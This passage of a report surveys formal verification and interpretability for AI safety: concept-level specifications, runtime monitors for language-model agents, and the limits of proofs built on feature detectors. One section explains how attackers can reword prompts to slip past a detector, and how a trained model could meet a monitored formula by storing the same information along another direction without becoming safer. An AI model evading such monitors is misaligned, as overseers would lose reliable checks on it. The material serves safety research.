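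Both programs shrank to equivalent three-line versions. They compute each character's share of the string, use the shares as scores and choose the character with the highest score. For "abbab" the shares are 0.4 for a and 0.6 for b, so the answer is b. Another extracted program handles brackets nested up to four deep. It allows a closing bracket when there have been more opening than closing brackets, and an opening bracket when the difference is less than four. The string may end when the two counts are equal.

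These short programs no longer match the network exactly. Huang and colleagues count an extraction as successful if the program and the network make the same predictions throughout the string on at least 90% of random inputs of length up to 150. The parts that remain in the program come from the network's own computation, but different training runs or pruning settings can produce different programs.

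The method worked only where networks could handle longer inputs than those they had trained on. This was true of 8 of the 11 algorithmic tasks, and the method worked on all 8. It was also true of 14 of the formal languages, and the method worked on 9 of them.

Huang and colleagues regard the failures as evidence that networks which don't generalise have no short program to find. That may often be true, but a single failure is hard to interpret, because the network may have no short program or the method may have missed it. On five languages, extraction failed even though the networks generalised. It failed on one network for nested brackets because the linear maps could not replace the network's rescaling steps, which has little to do with how the network tracks brackets.

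The researchers don't expect a whole language model to reduce to a simple program, because its training data are too varied. But they think the model might contain short programs for particular tasks, such as the induction heads that complete repeated sequences.

### Transformers with few connections

Another approach is to train language models in which most weights are zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that circuits for simple tasks are about 16 times smaller in these models than in ordinary models that predict text about equally well. Removing a circuit severely damages performance on its task. Making the circuits more accurate requires including more connections.

 

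We still have to interpret a circuit before we can extract a rule from it. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. Counting only nonzero weights matters because if 99% of a model's weights were zero and we counted each zero as explained, we would reach 99% before examining anything. We also have to combine the explanations of individual weights to get a rule. In the neuron at the start of this section, each weight is easy to describe, but "a and (b or c)" follows only from considering all the weights together with the threshold.

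Most models in use are not sparse. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with linear maps called bridges that convert each model's activations into the other's. Training makes text prediction work even when some layers come from the sparse model and others from the original. The sparse model is a kind of replacement network, and a rule read from it holds for the original only as far as the two compute the same thing.

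## Can safety requirements be stated in terms of a network's internal concepts?

The proofs in earlier sections all concern requirements that somebody could write down exactly, such as "output the largest of the four numbers". A verifier needs a condition on a language model's tokens or an image classifier's pixels, and nobody knows how to express requirements like "never help anyone build a weapon" or "never deceive the user" that way. Banning the word "anthrax", for example, would block a history lesson that mentions it but let through instructions for growing the bacteria if they didn't use the word.

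Deception is even harder to specify. Suppose a model reports that it has deleted a file that still exists. The report is a lie if the network represents the file as still there, but a mistake if it represents the file as deleted. The tokens are identical in both cases, so a definition of deception has to refer to something inside the network.

Some researchers therefore propose formulas whose basic statements are about internal features. For dangerous biology, one could be:

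for every prompt in a stated set, if the pathogen feature is above a threshold θ, then the model refuses.

This has the same form as the pairs (Φ, Ψ) at the start of the report, except that Φ is now a condition on activations. The formula is precise once someone chooses the feature, the threshold, the set of prompts and a test for what counts as a refusal. Those choices determine whether it expresses what people mean by "never help anyone build a weapon".

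### A specification language for concepts

*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) introduced a language of this kind for image classifiers. It has two kinds of basic statement. "Predict truck" means the classifier labels the image a truck, and "wheels > ears" means the concept of wheels is stronger in the image than that of ears. Formulas combine these with "and", "or" and "not". For example, "predict truck → wheels > ears" requires wheels to be stronger than ears whenever the classifier answers "truck".

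The language can also express that an image contains a concept. An image counts as containing "metallic" if that concept is stronger than every concept on a list of irrelevant ones. A developer can then require that an image with metal and wheels but no ears get the label "truck" or "car".

None of these formulas is true or false until somebody supplies a way to measure a concept's strength. Mangal and colleagues take theirs from CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. CLIP turns both images and texts into lists of 512 numbers, and training makes an image and its caption point in similar directions. The measurement works as follows:

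1. Average CLIP's vectors for several captions, such as "a photo of a metallic object". The result is the direction for "metallic".
2. Run the image through the classifier as far as its last hidden layer, which gives activations w.
3. Convert w into CLIP's space with the map z = Mw + d. The researchers fitted M and d so that z comes as close as possible to CLIP's own vector for the same image.
4. Take the cosine of the angle between z and the direction for "metallic".

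The map in step 3 serves much the same purpose as the bridges between a sparse model and an ordinary one. With this map, verification also takes little computation. The concept strengths and the classifier's answer both depend on the image only through w, so the verifier can ignore every layer before the last. In the classifier studied, a ResNet18 with ten classes, that leaves one linear layer. The length of z cancels when we compare two cosines, so the problem reduces to linear inequalities, which a standard solver settles in seconds.

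As a toy example, suppose w has two entries, w₁ for wheels and w₂ for ears, each between 0 and 1, and the classifier predicts "truck" when 2w₁ − w₂ is above 0.5. To check "predict truck → wheels > ears", the solver searches for a point where the classifier predicts "truck" but w₂ is at least as large as w₁. The point (0.8, 0.9) is a counterexample, because 1.6 − 0.9 = 0.7. No counterexample exists among points where w₂ is at most 0.4, because a "truck" prediction then requires w₁ to be above 0.25 + w₂/2, which exceeds w₂ by at least 0.05.

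### Where the formulas held

The results on the real classifier also depended on the choice of region. Mangal and colleagues used a set of images labeled with 18 attributes to derive 522 comparisons between concepts, 72 of them for trucks. They tried to verify only the comparisons that held for more than 95% of the training images. For each class, they started with the smallest box containing the activations of every image that the classifier put in that class, and the solver found counterexamples there. Violations became smaller when the box covered only correctly classified images, and smaller again when they split the truck images into 11 groups with similar patterns of active neurons and drew a box around each group.

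Every formula held in three of the small boxes, two for trucks and one for cars, but each of those boxes contained only a single point. Other boxes satisfied some formulas and violated others, and Mangal and colleagues conclude that the properties hold only in small regions. They attribute many of the violations to points in the boxes that don't correspond to any meaningful image. The boxes that Ladner and Althoff drew around paraphrases have the same problem, and nobody has a mathematical description of the activations that realistic inputs produce.

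A formula such as "predict truck → wheels > ears" does not guarantee that the classifier answers "truck" for the right reasons, although Mangal and colleagues regard it as a formal explanation because they think it does. If wheels are stronger than ears at every point in a box, the formula holds there even if the last layer ignores wheels. The map to CLIP is a kind of probe, so it cannot show that the classifier uses the information about wheels.

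As Mangal and colleagues acknowledge, their proofs are also sound only relative to how they measure concepts. The fitted map accounts for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's vectors. In one image, the classifier mistook a plane for a ship. CLIP recognised the plane, but its labelling step returned "ship" when given the classifier's converted activations. The researchers present this as evidence that the two spaces do not match exactly. It is arguably also the result the map should give, since the map is meant to show what the classifier represents, not what CLIP represents.

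### Formulas over conversations and plans

Language models produce sequences, so requirements on them often involve time. Linear temporal logic can express such requirements. According to *SoK: Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity* (2026), *TemporalGuard* treats a conversation as a sequence of states, translates each message into statements that are true or false, and checks formulas about the past. Such formulas can require an alarm within k steps, but they cannot limit the rate of false alarms over a moving window because that takes arithmetic.

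While *TemporalGuard*'s statements are about messages, the basic statements in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) are about embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a network converts camera images or other observations. Each basic statement is true when the current embedding lies within a distance ε of a reference embedding. A specification could then require that the embedding of a robot's camera view eventually come close to that of a loading dock and never come close to that of a staircase, without anyone defining either object in pixels.

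*RepV* (2025) comes closer to the original proposal for language models. It looks for signals of safety in a model's encoded activations and uses them to check whether a plan complies with rules written in ordinary language. It was developed because conventional formal methods handle ambiguous rules poorly, and language models that judge compliance offer no formal guarantee.

These runtime monitors check one run of a language model at a time and can intervene when they find a violation. They do not prove that the model's weights satisfy a formula for every prompt. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes runtime monitoring as the most mature approach and the only one with demonstrated use in production, though its guarantees cover only one step or a short horizon. In one of the studies, blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead agents to complete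 tasks safely.

The survey also reports that automatic translation from ordinary language usually produces well-formed formulas, but often the wrong ones. For example, "never send the data without approval" is correctly translated as G(send → P approve), where P means "at some earlier time". Replacing P with F, "at some later time", gives an equally well-formed formula, but a verifier using it would certify an agent that sends the data first and gets approval afterwards.

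### What a missed case does to a proved formula

Suppose somebody does prove the formula about pathogens for a language model. The requirement that people care about is

dangerous → refuse,

where "dangerous" means that the prompt really asks for help with a pathogen. The proof establishes

detected → refuse.

To derive the first statement from the second, we also need "dangerous → detected". Nobody can prove this, because "dangerous" has no formal definition. We can only test the detector on examples that people have labelled.

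If these tests show that the detector misses 5% of dangerous prompts, then out of 1,000 such prompts it responds to 950, and the model provably refuses all of those. For the other 50, the condition of the formula is false, so the formula is true whatever the model does. The model may still refuse some of them, but the proof does not cover them. If the detector never responds, the formula is true of every model.

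The 5% is an average over the test prompts, and an attacker can choose prompts that differ from them. If each new wording had an independent 5% chance of getting past the detector, 20 attempts would give a 64% chance of at least one success. Anyone who found a wording that worked could use it again and share it.

Lowering the threshold θ reduces misses but causes more false alarms, and the formula requires the model to refuse every prompt that triggers one. Suppose 100 out of a million prompts are dangerous, and the detector flags 95 of them along with 1% of the harmless prompts. A model that satisfies the formula must then refuse 95 dangerous prompts and 9,999 harmless ones.

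Better tests can tighten the estimate. If the detector misses none of 3,000 dangerous prompts, we can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below 0.1% on prompts from the same source. Even with a rigorous proof of the other half, the combined guarantee can be no stronger than this, because the chance that the model helps with a dangerous prompt is at most the chance that the detector misses it. A second detector could greatly reduce the miss rate, but only if it caught prompts that the first one missed.

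The implication "detected → refuse" is the easy half, because a developer can enforce it without analyzing the weights. A few lines of ordinary code can replace the model's reply with a refusal whenever the detector responds. A proof about the weights would matter more for a model that people can download, since they can delete that code. However, they can also retrain the model, which would invalidate the proof.

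A model trained to satisfy the formula can do so by refusing more often, or by keeping the feature below the threshold while storing the same information along another direction. In the second case, the formula would hold more often but the model would be no safer. The developers would therefore have to test the detector again after training, on prompts they had not used for training.

### How crisp are a network's concepts?

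All of this assumes the network has a feature that corresponds reasonably well to "pathogen". As described earlier, small changes in wording can alter the features read from replacement networks. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers could often read the network's own neurons instead. The essay challenges the view that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, a view his earlier work had helped to spread.

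Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers had treated it as a mixture of two unrelated concepts. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Cammarata noticed that both images contain a pointed, V-shaped contour, and that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. Another neuron, in a language model, first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this pattern, in which a neuron acquires related uses during training, recursive generalisation.

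Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* (2026) quotes Cammarata's preliminary estimates for Qwen3-32B. About 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main job, often with small offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model, but now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500.

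Some commentators compared the 1.7% with the 90%, but Mowshowitz objects that the two figures aren't comparable. The figures for GPT-2 XL at least concern the same model. With 500 neurons, sampling error is about four percentage points either way, too small to explain the increase. A change in what counts as interpretable might explain much of it, and critics focus on this possibility. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, said that Cammarata defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely and that several of his examples still seem to have more than one. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis, and a technical companion paper has not yet appeared.

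The dispute involves two easily confused claims. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so some neurons must respond to more than one feature, but *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against equating the two. A network with two neurons doesn't need superposition to represent two features, yet if it stores them along the diagonals, each neuron responds to both. Cammarata could therefore be right that many mixed neurons don't result from superposition, even if not every concept has its own neuron.

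A specification needs more than a neuron that responds mainly to one thing. When one neuron was labelled "cat", a formula with the condition "the cat neuron is active" would have applied to cars. The newer label, "V-shaped contour", describes the neuron better, but few safety requirements are about V shapes. Secondary responses that an interpreter can ignore may cause false alarms in a formula, as when the "iy" neuron responds to "do it yourself". Cammarata's audit measures whether somebody can describe a neuron, but a specification depends on how often the neuron responds when the concept is absent and how often it fails to respond when the concept is present.

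Concepts such as deception are likely to involve many neurons. Cammarata expects the components of deceptive behaviour to have a finer structure that researchers can discover only by looking. He suggests that mapping the whole network may be easier than searching for one vague concept, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours can mean. If so, a usable specification would replace the single statement "the model is deceiving" with a formula over many smaller features. Hindustan Times reports Nanda's worry that no such map is guaranteed to be complete. A neuron for pointed objects and one for socks might together contribute to a dangerous plan, and inspecting each neuron alone would not reveal it. Even if only 2–4% of poles are unexplained, that leaves 20,000 to 40,000 unexplained poles in every million.

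Dean Ball, in *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026), writes that solving interpretability would make possible, among other things, monitors that check a deployed model for deception in real time. He adds that Cammarata may be wrong, or right about the neurons but wrong about what follows. Better features would lower the miss rate in the example above and make a monitor more useful, but "dangerous → detected" would still have to be tested.

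### Proofs about AI systems in the world

Other researchers want proofs to cover a whole AI system, including its effects on the world. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that the only path to guaranteed control of very capable AI systems is to build them so that they provably satisfy human requirements. Mechanistic interpretability is central to their plan, in which a neural network learns a task and automated tools then extract what it has learned as ordinary code that a verifier can check. The tools need not be trustworthy, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

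In this plan, people run the extracted code instead of the network, so the proof doesn't depend on a feature detector, but it still needs a specification of what the code must do. Tegmark later helped develop MIPS, which produced the verified program for binary addition. That task has an exact specification, unlike "never deceive". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which he co-wrote with Sharkey and many others, describes greater assurance about AI behaviour as a potential benefit of future progress.

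*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes a framework with three parts: a world model that predicts the effects of actions, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof or a quantitative bound. This framework defines harm as a condition on the modelled world instead of on the network's activations. For example, a specification could limit the probability that a reactor's temperature exceeds a given value.

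Interpretability could help people inspect or extract a world model that a network has learned, but it is not essential here. If the verifier checks each proposed action against the world model, nobody needs to understand the network that proposed it. Dalrymple has pursued this approach through Safeguarded AI, a programme to which Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency allocated £59 million.

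Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), objects that a proof is about symbols and applies to the physical world only as far as the model behind it is accurate. He argues that for many of the most serious threats, researchers lack both good enough models and the detailed measurements needed to use them. For example, to prove that a DNA synthesis machine will never make anything harmful to people, we would need to predict what any possible sequence does in a human body. Dickson also doubts that AI will supply such models soon enough to help.

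One reply is that engineers have always worked with simplified models. They calculate the load on a bridge from idealised steel, add a safety margin and inspect the bridge afterwards. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise claim a guarantee only relative to the world model, so the question is whether useful models exist for a given danger. They exist for reactors, but Dickson's objection still applies to persuasion and the design of new pathogens, where an error in the model could be larger than any safety margin.

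A second reply is to prove something narrower. We can't prove that the DNA machine never makes anything harmful, but we may be able to prove that its software refuses every sequence on a given list. That proof wouldn't need a model of the human body, because it would only be about a program. Experts would still have to decide what belongs on the list.

Some advocates of formal methods in interpretability set similarly limited goals for language models. They want to prove universal claims about particular circuits over bounded sets of inputs, such as "this circuit cannot activate a forbidden feature on any prompt in this set". They don't expect anyone to prove that a large model never produces harmful output. Software engineers make a similar compromise when they prove that one routine never writes outside its own memory, without proving that the whole program never crashes.

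On this approach, a verifier should also search for failures of the detector by checking whether the bad behaviour can occur while the feature is inactive. A proof that it can't would show that the detector misses no cases. But this search requires a definition of the bad behaviour that doesn't use the feature. A list of forbidden DNA sequences would provide one, and the verifier could then try to prove that the output contains no sequence on the list whenever the feature is inactive. The feature would serve as a step in a proof about outputs, as the mechanism does in compact proofs. Deception has no definition in terms of outputs, so the verifier could not search for cases the detector misses.

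The other obstacle is scale. Even for bounded sets of prompts, verifiers still have difficulty with transformers far smaller than current language models. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* assessed methods for verifying language-model agents' plans by whether the methods are sound, complete, scalable, connected to the formulas' intended meaning, and compatible with useful behaviour. As of August 2026, none of them met all five criteria.
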